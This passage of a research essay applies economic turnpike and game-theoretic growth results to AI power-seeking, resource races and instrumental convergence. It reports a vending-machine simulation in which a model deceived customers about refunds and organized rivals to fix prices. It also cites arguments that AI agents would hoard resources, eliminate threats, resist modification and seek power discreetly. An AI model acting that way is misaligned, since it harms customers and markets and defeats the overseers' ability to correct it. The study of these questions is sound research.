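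Many owners who are equally patient can still get close to a single path within a bounded number of periods. If they care only about the end, they also accumulate first, and their different goals do not affect the mix of the total stock. If they consume along the way, the long-run mix can depend on what they want and how rich they were at the start. In both cases starting wealth can have a lasting effect, since an owner who begins with twice as much may stay twice as rich.

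### Unequal patience

Frank Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that if people differed in patience, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Robert Becker proved part of this in 1980, as *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) explains. His households earn wages and can own capital but cannot borrow. Becker showed that the economy has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. He did not show that the economy reaches that state, and it may not when time is modelled in separate periods. Becker and other economists later found equilibria that cycle forever, an equilibrium in which impatient households keep regaining capital, and another in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

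Mitra and Sorger proved the full conjecture for continuous time. After some finite date the most patient household owns all the capital, and the economy then approaches Becker's steady state. This happens even if that household starts with no capital and has to save out of its wages.

Households that can borrow against their future wages may end up worse off than those in Becker's model. Bewley showed that consumption falls to zero in finite time for all but the most patient households. In Le Van and Vailakis's model it approaches zero without reaching it, because they assume that the first small amount of consumption is extremely valuable. In both cases, the households voluntarily sell their future income to consume more early on.

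In Negishi's sum, an owner with discount factor βᵢ has effective weight λᵢβᵢᵗ in period t, so a less patient owner loses influence in every period. Suppose two owners with logarithmic utility start with equal consumption and have discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94. The less patient owner's share of consumption falls to 26 per cent after 100 periods and to half a per cent after 500. If its discount factor were 0.90 instead, its share would be below half a per cent after only 100 periods.

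Because the effective weights shift, the planner's problem is different in every period, and the economy can drift as it does when technology changes. *Optimal Growth with Heterogeneous Agents and the Twisted Turnpike* (Becker 2012) gives an example. In Le Van and Vailakis's model, the total stock converges to the level that the most patient owners would choose if nobody else existed, so in the long run the economy again behaves as if it had a single kind of planner.

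Jeffrey Coles extended the theory to many goods. In 1985 he proved that an economy with constant returns, whose consumers may have different discount factors, converges to the von Neumann facet, the set of production plans with no value loss. *Equilibrium turnpike theory with time-separable utility* (Coles 1986) allows utility functions and discount rates to vary more generally. As in the single-planner case, convergence to the facet does not determine which of several equally good mixes the economy will hold.

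AI agents could easily differ in patience, since a risk of shutdown can make some of them discount the future. An agent that expects to run indefinitely would gradually come to own nearly everything it shares with a less patient one. Unequal patience weakens the claim that accumulation comes first, which may hold only for the most patient owners. But it strengthens the claim about starting points, since the most patient owner can end up with all the capital from almost any start. This may take a very long time if the others are only slightly less patient.

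### What the market has to provide

All these theorems assume that no owner is large enough to influence prices. They also assume that property is secure, so owners can count on keeping what they build. Most also assume complete markets, in which owners can contract today for any good at any future date. Becker's ban on borrowing violates only this last assumption, and in discrete time that is enough to allow permanent cycles and waste.

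AI agents might fail to meet the assumption of complete markets in particular. A lender who cannot take an agent to court, or who doubts that the agent will still be running in ten years, has little reason to lend to it. Agents with good plans and few assets would then grow more slowly than Negishi's planner would choose. Convexity matters too, because under increasing returns there may be no prices at which every owner is content with the planner's choice.

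### What theorems about power-seeking leave unproved

A single owner can also fail to be an optimizer if it doesn't pursue one aim consistently. Thorstad notes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that many arguments for instrumental convergence assume that agents have goals and optimize them, which may not be obviously true. He sets that problem aside and argues that the power-seeking theorems fall short even for agents that do optimize.

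One of Thorstad's two main targets is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves between states that carry rewards, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. Staying on is the better choice under most ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states, because it keeps more states within reach. Thorstad objects that designers do not assign rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, and most reshufflings of the true moral values would favour one of the three bad options, but that is no reason to expect the person to choose one of them.

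He also adds a new option called Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most rewards now favour entering Dreamland and staying there. If a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, then the number of states was never good evidence about shutdown either. If the agent would enter Dreamland, then designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

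Even if the counting were sound, Turner and colleagues proved only that agents tend to keep their options open. They conjectured that agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad adds that the agent in such models is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so.

The counting objection doesn't apply to Radner's theorem, because the theorem covers every final preference that meets its conditions, rather than most preferences on some list. But it assumes a planner that cares only about final stocks, and it gives no reason to think anyone will build one.

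The results on unequal patience suggest what may be the best reply to Thorstad. He asks for proof that a wide range of agents would seek power, but a few such agents might be enough. Suppose that in the two-good economy, ordinary owners consume 5 per cent of their wealth each period and reinvest the rest, while one agent consumes nothing until the end. The agent's wealth grows by 10 per cent a period and everyone else's by 4.5 per cent. If the agent starts with 1 per cent of all wealth, it has 63 per cent after 100 periods, without breaking any rules.

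This reply does not establish the catastrophic claim that Thorstad wants proved. An agent with a large share of the wealth does not necessarily have permanent control, because people could tax it, regulate it or switch it off. Somebody also has to create such an agent and let it keep what it earns. But the reply does make the typical agent's goals less important and people's ability to restrain an unusual agent more important.

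### Whether AI systems act as consistent optimizers

Long business simulations give some evidence about consistency. In *Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, 2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is easy, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

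The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for one human player, but its worst run ended below $500. Every model had runs in which it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got sidetracked, and it rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up.

Later models did much better. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year, again starting with $500. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average balance of about $8,000. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. It promised customers refunds that it did not send, and in a version with competing machines, it organized its rivals to fix prices. A model can therefore pursue one aim for a long time and act unethically to achieve it, at least in a simulation and when its instructions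 encourage this. Price fixing also violates the assumption that owners take prices as given.

Teams of AI agents may not act as a single optimizer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead model directing several helpers beat a single model by 90 per cent on an internal test of research tasks, but early versions sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) describes teams whose members withheld information or ignored what the others told them. Such a team has no prices to coordinate it, so Negishi's argument does not apply, and it behaves like one planner only as far as its members share information and follow the lead model.

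How much inconsistency the turnpike result can tolerate depends on its form:

- **A changing final goal.** Suppose a system in the two-good economy wants good 1 on some days and good 2 on others, but always cares only about the final stock. It still holds an even mix until the last output. All four claims survive.
- **Occasional lapses.** Suppose a system spends one period in 20 at a mix of 80:20. It is on the turnpike 95 per cent of the time, but after 100 periods it has only a third of what it could have had. Accumulation still comes first, and different goals usually lead to the same mix. The number of exceptions, however, now grows with the horizon.
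- **Breakdowns without recovery.** If a system has a 1 per cent chance of derailing for good in each period, it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 periods. None of the claims is safe over a long horizon.
- **Short-sightedness.** A system that treats every period as the last takes all its output in the good it wants. In the two-good economy it can then produce nothing more, so it never accumulates at all.

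The early vending-machine failures look most like breakdowns without recovery. People can limit the damage by restarting a system or checking its work, and a system that learned to detect its own mistakes could also limit it. Either approach would turn permanent breakdowns into occasional lapses and bring the system's behaviour much closer to the turnpike.

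## Rivals who each build their own capital

The owners in the last section took prices as given because each was too small to affect them. Large owners cannot ignore each other, because when one builds a factory, the price of its product falls and its rivals earn less from the factories they already have.

Economists model this situation as a differential game, in which players act continuously and their actions gradually change one or more stocks. In the games covered here, each player's investment changes only its own stock, unlike in games over a shared stock such as a fishery. But each player's payoff depends on everyone's stocks.

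Suppose two owners hold K₁ and K₂ units of capital. Each unit makes one unit of output a year, which sells at a price of 12 − K₁ − K₂, so owner 1 earns K₁(12 − K₁ − K₂). Holding a unit of capital costs 3 a year. One more unit would bring owner 1 about 12 − 2K₁ − K₂, which is the price minus the revenue it loses on its existing output because the price falls. Owner 1 stops expanding when this equals 3, and owner 2 does the same. Both conditions hold when each owner has 3 units, for a total of 6.

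A joint owner would hold only 4.5 units, because it would count the loss on both owners' sales. The two rivals together hold 6 units, a third more, but earn 18 a year compared with the joint owner's 20.25. Three rivals would hold 6.75 units in total, and ten would hold about 8.2. As the number of rivals grows, the total approaches 9, the amount that price-taking owners would hold, at which the price only just covers the cost of capital.

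Separate ownership has the opposite effect, reducing total capital, when each owner's capital raises the other's earnings. If owner 1 earned K₁(12 − K₁ + ½K₂) and owner 2 earned K₂(12 − K₂ + ½K₁), separate owners would hold 12 units in total and a joint owner would hold 18.

### Fixed plans and reactions

Rivals' behavior depends on whether they can react to each other. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player fixes its whole investment schedule in advance, and each schedule is the best reply to the others. If one player unexpectedly built twice as much as planned, the others would still follow their original schedules.

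In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, each player instead follows a rule that sets its investment according to everyone's current stocks. Each rule must be the best reply to the others from every combination of stocks, including combinations the players never expected to reach.

A single planner who faces no uncertainty does equally well with a fixed plan or a rule, because nothing unexpected happens. For rivals, the outcome can depend on which they use. If they follow rules, an owner who builds more today can make a rival build less tomorrow, which gives each owner an extra reason to build.

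### Convergence from any starting stocks

Fershtman and Muller (1984), in *Capital Accumulation Games of Infinite Duration*, proved the basic convergence result for open-loop equilibria. Each firm's capital follows

dKᵢ/dt = Iᵢ − mᵢKᵢ,

where Iᵢ is its investment and mᵢ is the rate at which its capital wears out. Capital can also mean something intangible, such as the goodwill that a firm builds by advertising and loses as customers forget. Each firm maximizes its profits πᵢ(K₁, K₂) minus its investment costs Cᵢ(Iᵢ), added up over an infinite horizon and discounted at a rate r.

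The theorem requires a firm's profit to rise with its own capital, but by less for each extra unit, and to fall as its rival's capital grows. An extra unit of investment must cost more the faster a firm is already investing, and the first small amount must cost almost nothing. Under these conditions and some technical limits, the game has at least one equilibrium.

To prove this, Fershtman and Muller start with any pair of capital paths, one for each firm. Each firm has exactly one best reply to the other's path, so every pair of paths determines a pair of best replies. An extension of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that for some pair, the best replies are the same two paths, so each firm's path is the best reply to the other's.

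The firms' stocks can stay constant when, for each firm,

(r + mᵢ) · Cᵢ′(mᵢKᵢ) = ∂πᵢ/∂Kᵢ.

The left-hand side is the yearly cost of holding one more unit and replacing what wears out. The right-hand side is the extra profit from that unit. Only one pair of stocks satisfies both equations if the firms' effects on their own returns are strong enough compared with their effects on each other's. In the duopoly, each unit of a firm's capital lowers its own return on further capital by 2 and its rival's by 1, so the condition holds because 2 × 2 is greater than 1 × 1.

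When the stationary point is unique in this way, an equilibrium path leads to it from any starting stocks. We can see this in the duopoly by adding a cost for rapid change. Suppose that changing a stock at a rate of I units a year costs 50 × I², and that owners weigh all years equally. If owner 1 starts with 6 units and owner 2 with none, their open-loop paths are 3 + 3e^(−0.1t) and 3 − 3e^(−0.1t):

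| Year | Owner 1 | Owner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 4.10 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 3.41 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 3.02 | 2.98 |

The starting point can matter if the owners affect each other strongly enough. Suppose owner 1 earns K₁(12 − K₁ − 3K₂) and owner 2 earns K₂(12 − K₂ − 3K₁). Besides the even split, there are now two stationary points where one owner has 4.5 units and the other has none. The point the owners reach can depend on who had more at the start.

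Fershtman and Muller warn that they proved only that a convergent equilibrium exists, so the same game might have others that do not converge. They add that their proofs extend to many firms, but that extending them to several kinds of capital is considerably more difficult. Their theorem therefore covers how much capital each rival holds, but not the mix of goods, which was the subject of Radner's theorem.

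### Long games with an end

*Turnpike properties of capital accumulation games* (Fershtman and Muller, 1986) extended the analysis to games with a finite horizon. The equilibrium stays near the stationary point for most of a long game, then moves away near the end because investment stops being worthwhile.

Takahashi and Dockner (1993), in *Turnpike Properties and Comparative Dynamics of General Capital Accumulation Games*, proved convergence for a more general class of games. Their condition is a dominant diagonal, meaning that a firm's own capital affects its marginal profit more than all its rivals' capital together. The duopoly satisfies this condition, but with three owners it fails, because the own effect of 2 only equals the sum of the two rival effects of 1 each. Convergence still holds, because the example meets strict diagonal concavity, the condition used in *A Turnpike Theory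 for Infinite Horizon Open-Loop Competitive Processes* (1994), with any number of owners.

*Turnpike Property of Nonzero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Sun, Wu and Yuan, 2026) extends Trélat and Zuazua's exponential bound from a single optimizer to open-loop rivals. It covers games where stocks respond linearly to the players' actions and costs are quadratic.

The result covers any number of players, under three conditions:

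- Each player's cost is convex in the stocks, and its own actions are always costly.
- The game has exactly one open-loop equilibrium for every horizon, and a matrix used to calculate it does not become harder and harder to invert as the horizon grows.
- The stocks and their shadow prices follow the same saddle pattern as for a single optimizer, with the right number of directions leading in and out and no neutral ones.

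In an example with neutral directions, Sun and colleagues find infinitely many solutions for the players' steady actions, so there is no single turnpike. The condition on convex costs is also restrictive. The duopoly fails it because the product K₁K₂ in owner 1's profit prevents that owner's cost from being convex in both stocks together. The duopoly still converges, so the condition is not necessary for convergence.

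Adding more rivals need not lengthen the periods spent far from the turnpike. Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Turnpike Properties in Linear Quadratic Gaussian N-Player Differential Games*, study players who each control their own randomly disturbed state and observe only that state. If the players' costs and technologies are similar enough in scale, the average squared distance from the turnpike has a bound of the same form, which does not depend on the number of players.

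These theorems need a different proof from Radner's, which relies on the best plan doing at least as well as the comparison path. Rivals don't generally follow the best joint plan; the duopolists together earn 18 a year when they could earn 20.25. *System-Theoretic Analysis of Dynamic Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Hall, Dörfler and Faulwasser, 2025) therefore assumes that the players' total cost exceeds the cost of staying at the stationary point by no more than a fixed amount, however long the horizon. It also requires a value loss only along equilibrium paths, because the joint owner's 4.5 units would be a counterexample to a loss along every possible path. With these changes, a form of the value-loss argument limits the time that open-loop rivals spend away from the turnpike.

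### What each owner wants

In Sun and colleagues' theorem, the turnpike is the solution of a one-period game in which each player chooses the steady action that minimizes its own running cost, given the others' actions. The turnpike therefore depends on what players want along the way, but not on what they want at the end.

Suppose the duopoly with costly adjustment lasts 100 years, and owner 1 gains an extra 30 for every unit of capital it holds at the end. Owner 1 finishes with 5.4 units and owner 2 with 2.4. But in year 50 they hold 3.03 and 2.97 units, even if owner 1 started with 6 and owner 2 with none. If owner 2 valued final capital instead, their holdings in the middle of the game would be nearly the same.

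Now suppose owner 1 values each unit of capital at 3 a year for its own sake, which cancels its holding cost. The stationary point moves to 5 units for owner 1 and 2 for owner 2. Both owners still reach it wherever they start and stay near it for most of a long game. But an observer who knew only the technology and owner 2's goal could no longer predict owner 2's stock.

Part of this change would happen without rivalry, since a single owner with the same taste for capital would hold 6 units instead of 4.5. Radner's planner avoids the problem because it cares only about the final state. Rivalry makes the problem worse because each owner's stock then depends on everyone's goals.

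Agents with different final goals can share an intermediate goal. If one agent ultimately wants paperclips, another wants staples, and both expect to buy them, each may maximize profit until then. Each would hold 3 units of capital. But an agent that uses the product itself gains from a low price, so it might build more capital to bring the price down.

When owners are rivals, liking capital for its own sake can also raise an owner's profit. With 5 units to owner 2's 2, owner 1 makes a profit of 10 a year, not counting the pleasure it takes in owning capital, compared with 9 when it cared only about profit. It gains because owner 2 expects it to hold a large stock and so builds less. If people give more resources to the AI agents that earn the most, competition could favour agents that want capital more than profit alone would justify.

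### When rivals react to each other

Reactions can change where the rivals end up. Fershtman and Kamien (1987), in *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, studied two firms selling a good whose price adjusts gradually to the amount they supply. As the adjustment becomes faster, the open-loop price approaches the price of a Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm chooses its output once, taking the other's as given. When the firms react, the price approaches a lower level.

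The duopoly behaves similarly. If both owners follow rules that depend linearly on current stocks, they end up with about 3.34 units each instead of 3 (6.67 in total). Their profits fall from 9 to about 7.8 each, because each builds more, hoping to make the other build less. Cellini and Lambertini (2004), in *Dynamic Oligopoly with Sticky Prices*, likewise found that firms produce more and charge less when they can react, so firms prefer the open-loop equilibrium and consumers prefer the equilibria in which firms react.

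Part of this difference may come from the mathematics. In the duopoly, the total stays at 6.67 however low the cost of changing a stock becomes, although one might expect the dynamic game to approach the one-period game as that cost falls. *Technical Note–Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices* examines this result in Fershtman and Kamien's model and attributes it to the way continuous-time models take the limit. The remaining gap between the two games is therefore weak evidence about real rivals who can adjust almost instantly.

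A game between rivals who react to each other can still have a turnpike. In *Turnpike Properties in a Finite-Horizon Differential Game*, Fershtman and Kamien (1990) found two equilibrium price paths for a sticky-price duopoly with a fixed end. Both paths stay close to the stationary equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game except near the start and the end. But economists know less about this case in general. Sun and colleagues note that nobody has proved their exponential bound for players who react, because the equations needed for the proof might not converge.

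### Building first to keep others out

When investment is hard to reverse, an owner that builds first may be able to permanently discourage a later one from building. Spence (1979) analysed how much firms in growing markets should invest to discourage rivals, and found that firms that enter early or can grow quickly have the opportunity to do so. *Capital as a Commitment* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1983) returned to the question.

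Suppose owner 1 can build before owner 2 arrives, neither can ever sell its capital, and the capital never wears out. Owner 2 must also pay a fixed cost every year if it enters. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe three possible outcomes, which the economist Joe Bain distinguished in 1956. Entry is blockaded if the later firm stays out even when the first ignores the threat. It is deterred if the first firm changes its investment to keep the other out, and accommodated if keeping it out would cost too much. The duopoly can have any of these outcomes:

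| Owner 2's fixed cost per year | Owner 1's stock | Owner 2's stock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 0 | Blockaded |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | Deterred |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | Deterred |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | Accommodated |

At a fixed cost of 1, owner 1 has no active competitor but still holds more capital than two equal rivals would together. It makes 14 a year, compared with about 10 if it let owner 2 enter.

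In every row, the two owners would swap places if owner 2 had arrived first, even though they have the same technology and want the same thing. The starting point therefore has a permanent effect. This depends on owner 1's capital not wearing out and being impossible to sell. Suppose owner 1 has 5 units and owner 2 enters anyway with 2. Owner 1 would then prefer 3.5, but it cannot sell the rest. If its capital wore out, it would let the stock shrink. A patient rival that foresaw this might enter despite some early losses. If there were also no fixed cost, the early lead would fade, as it did in the table of open-loop paths.

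Building early can also leave all the rivals worse off. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, points out that open-loop models rule out preemption by assuming that rivals follow their original plans whatever happens. He studies two identical firms that can add capital at any time and react to each other's stocks. If the firms follow the simplest rules, they fall into what he calls a "preemption trap", investing so early and so much that new capital earns nothing beyond its cost. In the duopoly, profits would disappear in the same way once the total stock reached 9, twice what a joint owner would hold.

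Steg also finds equilibria in which the firms keep some profit. Neither firm gains from overbuilding because its rival would respond by investing more too. There are many such equilibria, with different amounts of investment. Predicting which one the firms will follow requires knowing what they expect of each other, as well as the technology, the starting stocks and both firms' goals.

AI agents could face either kind of rivalry. Fixed plans may describe them fairly well if they can't see each other's capital stocks, but agents that can see them have a reason to build early. A lead in chips would probably fade, since chips lose much of their value within a few years, while a lead in sites and grid connections could last much longer. Agents able to make binding agreements might avoid the race and hold the 4.5 units a joint owner would, much as Claude Opus 4.6 organized its rivals to fix prices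 in the vending-machine simulation.

### Which of the four claims survive rivalry

The claim that accumulation comes first holds only in part. These owners earn profits from the beginning, build until another unit is no longer profitable, and then replace what wears out. Rivalry usually makes them build more in total, and the chance to keep others out makes them build sooner. The models do not include what owners do with their profits, and an agent with unlimited wants could invest them in another market.

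The claim that different goals lead to the same mix of capital fails when rivals care about what happens along the way. It can still hold when they care only about the end, although these theorems concern the amount of capital each rival holds more than the mix. The failure weakens the precise comparison with Radner's theorem more than it weakens instrumental convergence, because in the example where one owner loved capital and the other did not, both still wanted a substantial stock.

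In the open-loop theorems, the starting point stops mattering if the rivals' effects on each other are not too strong. It does matter when capital is durable and hard to sell, and an early owner can build enough to make later entry smaller or unprofitable. The bound on time spent away from a stationary point applies to the rivals' own stationary point. Two groups of rivals with different goals can have different stationary points, and the time the groups spend apart then grows with the horizon.

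## Rivals who share or can seize resources

The duopolists in the last section competed for customers, but each had sole control of its own capital. When agents share a stock of resources, or can seize each other's, a rival may take what an agent leaves to grow.

### A fishery with two fleets

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, studied two countries that fish the same waters. In each period they take catches a₁ and a₂ from a stock z. The remaining fish breed, so the next period's stock is

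(z − a₁ − a₂)^α,

where α is between zero and one. If nobody fished, the stock would settle at 1. Each country maximizes the discounted sum of the logarithms of its catches, and both play a Markov-perfect equilibrium, so they can react to the current stock.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.95. A single owner leaves 47.5 per cent of the fish in the water each period, and the stock settles at 0.475. Two rival countries each catch 34 per cent, which leaves 31 per cent. Their stock settles at 0.31, according to the formula in Amir's survey, *Stochastic Games in Economics and Related Fields*. Each country overfishes because it gives up the whole of any fish it spares and gets only part of the benefit. In the long run, their combined catch is 14 per cent smaller than a single owner's.

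The rivals still have a turnpike, at this lower level. Stocks that start at 0.01 and 1 reach 0.28 and 0.32 after five periods, and both eventually settle at 0.31. Amir reports that the game also has an equilibrium when it ends at a fixed date, and that the equilibrium strategies approach those of the endless game as that date moves later. In the example, the rivals leave 30.6 per cent of the stock when five more periods remain, 19 per cent when one more remains, and nothing in the last period. The result does not depend on what each country uses its fish for, as long as both value what they make from it in the same logarithmic way.

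More rivals lower the turnpike further. Five would keep a stock of 0.15, and ten would keep 0.08. Patience raises the stock only a little, since almost perfectly patient rivals would keep about 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an equally patient single owner.

Sharing also changes who benefits from patience. Among private owners, the most patient can end up with all the capital. In the fishery, if one country's discount factor falls to 0.5 while the other's stays at 0.95, the impatient country takes 59 per cent of the stock each period and the patient one only 22 per cent. The patient country leaves more fish because it values future catches more, but its rival then takes much of what it leaves.

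Threats can restore the efficient stock. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the countries base their catches on the whole history of play. They can then agree on smaller catches and threaten to return to Levhari and Mirman's strategies if either one cheats. In the example, this threat can sustain the single owner's stock if both discount factors are above about 0.55. But each country must be able to see what the other has caught, and AI agents that can hide their withdrawals would not meet this condition.

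### Agents that care only about the end

Radner's planner can be the worst partner in a shared fishery, even though it never wants to consume early.

Suppose two agents share a stock that grows by a factor of 1.1 each period. At any time, either can move any amount into a private store, where it is safe but does not grow. If both try to take everything in the same period, they split it equally. Each agent cares only about how much it has after 100 periods.

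A starting stock of one unit that grows by 10 per cent each period reaches about 13,780 after 100 periods, so if both agents wait until the end, each gets about 6,890. But in the period before the last, an agent that takes everything gets the whole stock, while one that waits gets half of a stock 10 per cent larger. Both therefore grab a period early. Knowing this, each wants to grab a period before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period, so both grab at the start and each gets half a unit.

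Waiting can be an equilibrium if the stock grows fast enough. If it tripled every period, an agent that waited would get half of three units next period instead of one unit now. Even then, an agent that expected its rival to grab would grab too. Private stores that are secure and also grow solve the problem more reliably. If they too grew by a factor of 1.1, the agents could divide the stock at the start and lose nothing. If they grew by a factor of 1.05, each agent would end with about 66 units.

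### Growth with a shared stock and a private store

The same conflict can slow or reverse growth among agents who consume along the way. Suppose n agents share a capital stock K that yields a return A:

dK/dt = A·K − c₁ − c₂ − … − cₙ.

Each agent's utility is the logarithm of its consumption cᵢ, and it discounts the future at a rate ρ. With logarithmic utility, an agent consumes a fraction ρ of the stock it can draw on each year, whatever the return. Here every agent can draw on the whole stock, so each consumes ρK, and the stock grows at the rate

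A − nρ.

If A is 5 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, the stock grows by 4 per cent a year with one agent, stays constant with five and shrinks by 1 per cent a year with six. A joint owner would consume 1 per cent of the stock a year and keep growth at 4 per cent, however many people it served.

In 1992 Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco added a private store that earns a lower but secure return b. Long and Sorger (2004), in *Insecure Property Rights and Growth*, extended their model, and compare the private store to a bank account in a foreign country with secure property rights. Suppose each agent withdraws a fraction x of the shared stock every year. To any one agent, the shared stock then earns A minus what the others withdraw. Agents keep wealth in both places only if the returns are equal:

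A − (n − 1)x = b.

So x is (A − b)/(n − 1), and the shared stock grows at the rate

A − nx = (nb − A)/(n − 1).

A appears with a minus sign, so a more productive stock grows more slowly. Economists call this the voracity effect. A higher return makes the shared stock more attractive until the agents' extra withdrawals cancel the advantage. With two agents and a private return of 3 per cent, the shared stock grows by 1 per cent a year if A is 5 per cent, stays constant if A is 6 per cent, and shrinks by 1 per cent a year if A is 7 per cent.

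Adding agents now makes the stock grow faster. With three agents and A at 6 per cent, it grows by 1.5 per cent a year instead of staying constant. For each agent, the others' withdrawals must still add up to A − b, so each withdraws less when there are more of them. The formula applies only while withdrawals at least cover consumption, which in these examples requires x to be 1 per cent or more.

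Making withdrawals more costly can slow growth. Long and Sorger assume that agents value wealth for its own sake, including wealth in the shared stock. The cost then makes leaving wealth there more attractive, and the returns to leaving it and withdrawing it balance only if the other agents withdraw more, which slows growth. A limit on the speed of withdrawal can also add a second equilibrium, in which everyone empties the shared stock as fast as the limit allows.

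### Many equilibria from one technology

Overuse is common in these games but not inevitable. *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) shows that rivals may even use a resource too little. For example, each may expect the other to consume much more if the stock falls below some high level, so neither lets it fall. The rivals' payoffs are still lower than they could be. *How Different Can Strategic Models Be?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1990) concerns games in which equilibria may not exist or may be chaotic.

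Other games have too many equilibria to allow a prediction. In *Existence and properties of equilibria for a dynamic game on productive assets*, Dockner and Sorger (1996) constructed infinitely many equilibria for two agents who share a productive asset. In all of them, the agents consume too much and the long-run stock is too low.

Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, allowed any number of identical agents. He proved that if the resource is productive enough and the starting stock is high enough, some equilibria keep the stock as close as one likes to the efficient level for as long as one likes. The stock later falls to a lower level and stays there. An observer who saw centuries of efficient management therefore couldn't infer that it would last.

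Sorger shows that the same game has an equilibrium in which everyone exhausts the resource as fast as possible if there are enough agents, if they are impatient enough, or if each can extract fast enough. Suppose a stock x grows at the rate x(1 − x), utility is the square root of consumption, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, and each agent can extract at most 0.5 a year. The fastest exhaustion is then an equilibrium for three agents but not for two, and three agents would empty a full stock in about nine months. Yet the three agents also have equilibria that preserve the resource forever, and which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

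*On the sustainability of a common property resource* (Akao and Sorger, 2012) proves that almost any smooth enough path, including a chaotic one, is an equilibrium of some shared-resource game. The construction can require the agents to be extremely impatient. In one chaotic example, the discount factor is about 0.01, so the agents hardly care about the next period. The theorem therefore rules out a general prediction for shared-resource games, but it does not show that patient agents are likely to behave chaotically.

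### Spending on arms

Agents may also take what others have produced. Economists such as Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas have modelled this by letting each side divide its resources between production and fighting.

In a simple version, two agents have 100 units each. Whatever they don't spend on arms becomes output, and each gets a share of the total output equal to its share of the arms. In equilibrium each spends 50 units on arms, so both end with half of what they would have had if neither had armed. With five such agents, each would spend 80 units on arms.

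Wealth gives little advantage here. If one agent has 70 units and the other 30, each spends 25 on arms and ends with 25. A poor agent gives up less output by arming, so it can match its rival. An agent with 10 units against a rival's 90 spends everything on arms and ends with about 22.

How much an agent spends on arms depends on how much it can lose. If each agent can protect 80 per cent of its output and they fight over the rest, each spends only 10 of its 100 units on arms. Even this may stop growth. In the two-good economy used to explain the proof, spending 10 per cent of its stock on arms every period would reduce an agent's growth factor from 1.1 to 0.99.

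An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would arm to the same extent if each could use any output it won. Arming is therefore a shared subgoal that does not exist in Radner's economy.

### When it pays to deny resources to others

Protecting one's own stock differs from destroying a rival's. Suppose two agents have 100 units each and will eventually fight, with the winner taking both stocks. Each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its stock raised to a power m, so a higher m makes a small lead more decisive.

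| m | Expected gain from adding 10 units to one's own stock | Expected gain from destroying 10 of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 |
| 8 | 43 | 33 |

When m is 1, destroying the rival's stock improves the agent's chances but shrinks the prize by as much. As m rises, destroying the rival's stock becomes almost as valuable to the agent as growing its own. Destruction can then be the better choice if it takes fewer resources, as when an agent can disable a power line with far fewer resources than it would need to build one. Agents have less reason to destroy each other's stocks when they need each other. If one agent owns all of good 1 and its rival owns all of good 2, destroying the rival's stock would leave the first agent unable to produce anything.

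A race to develop advanced AI could resemble the high-m case, particularly if growth accelerates and a small head start becomes a large lead. Suppose two developers can each be careful, with a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, or hurry, with a 20 per cent risk. The winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. If both are careful, each can expect 49.5. A developer that hurries against a careful rival finishes first and can expect 80, so both hurry and each can expect only 40.

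If the loser instead received 80, a developer with a careful rival would do better to be careful too. A developer that expected its rival to hurry would still hurry, because its own care could not prevent the disaster. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, studies a more general race and finds that the danger can increase when there are more competitors or when they know more about each other's progress.

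Writers on AI risk have long included security among the convergent goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that even an agent that only calculates digits of π would have reasons to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds the subgoal of getting other agents to do what the AI wants, for instance by stopping them from modifying it. It also warns that punishing visible power-seeking during training could reward systems for seeking power discreetly.

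The examples support these claims only under certain conditions. Security takes resources away from growth when others can seize a large part of an agent's output, and denial becomes attractive when a small lead can decide the outcome. Growth remains useful in both cases because it provides resources for arms and increases the chance of winning. Thorstad would point out that an agent won't necessarily try to eliminate a rival just because doing so would be useful.

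### Experiments with language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests how AI agents treat a shared resource in a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five copies of a language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. If fewer than 5 tons of fish are left, the lake collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The agents can safely take 10 tons each per month.

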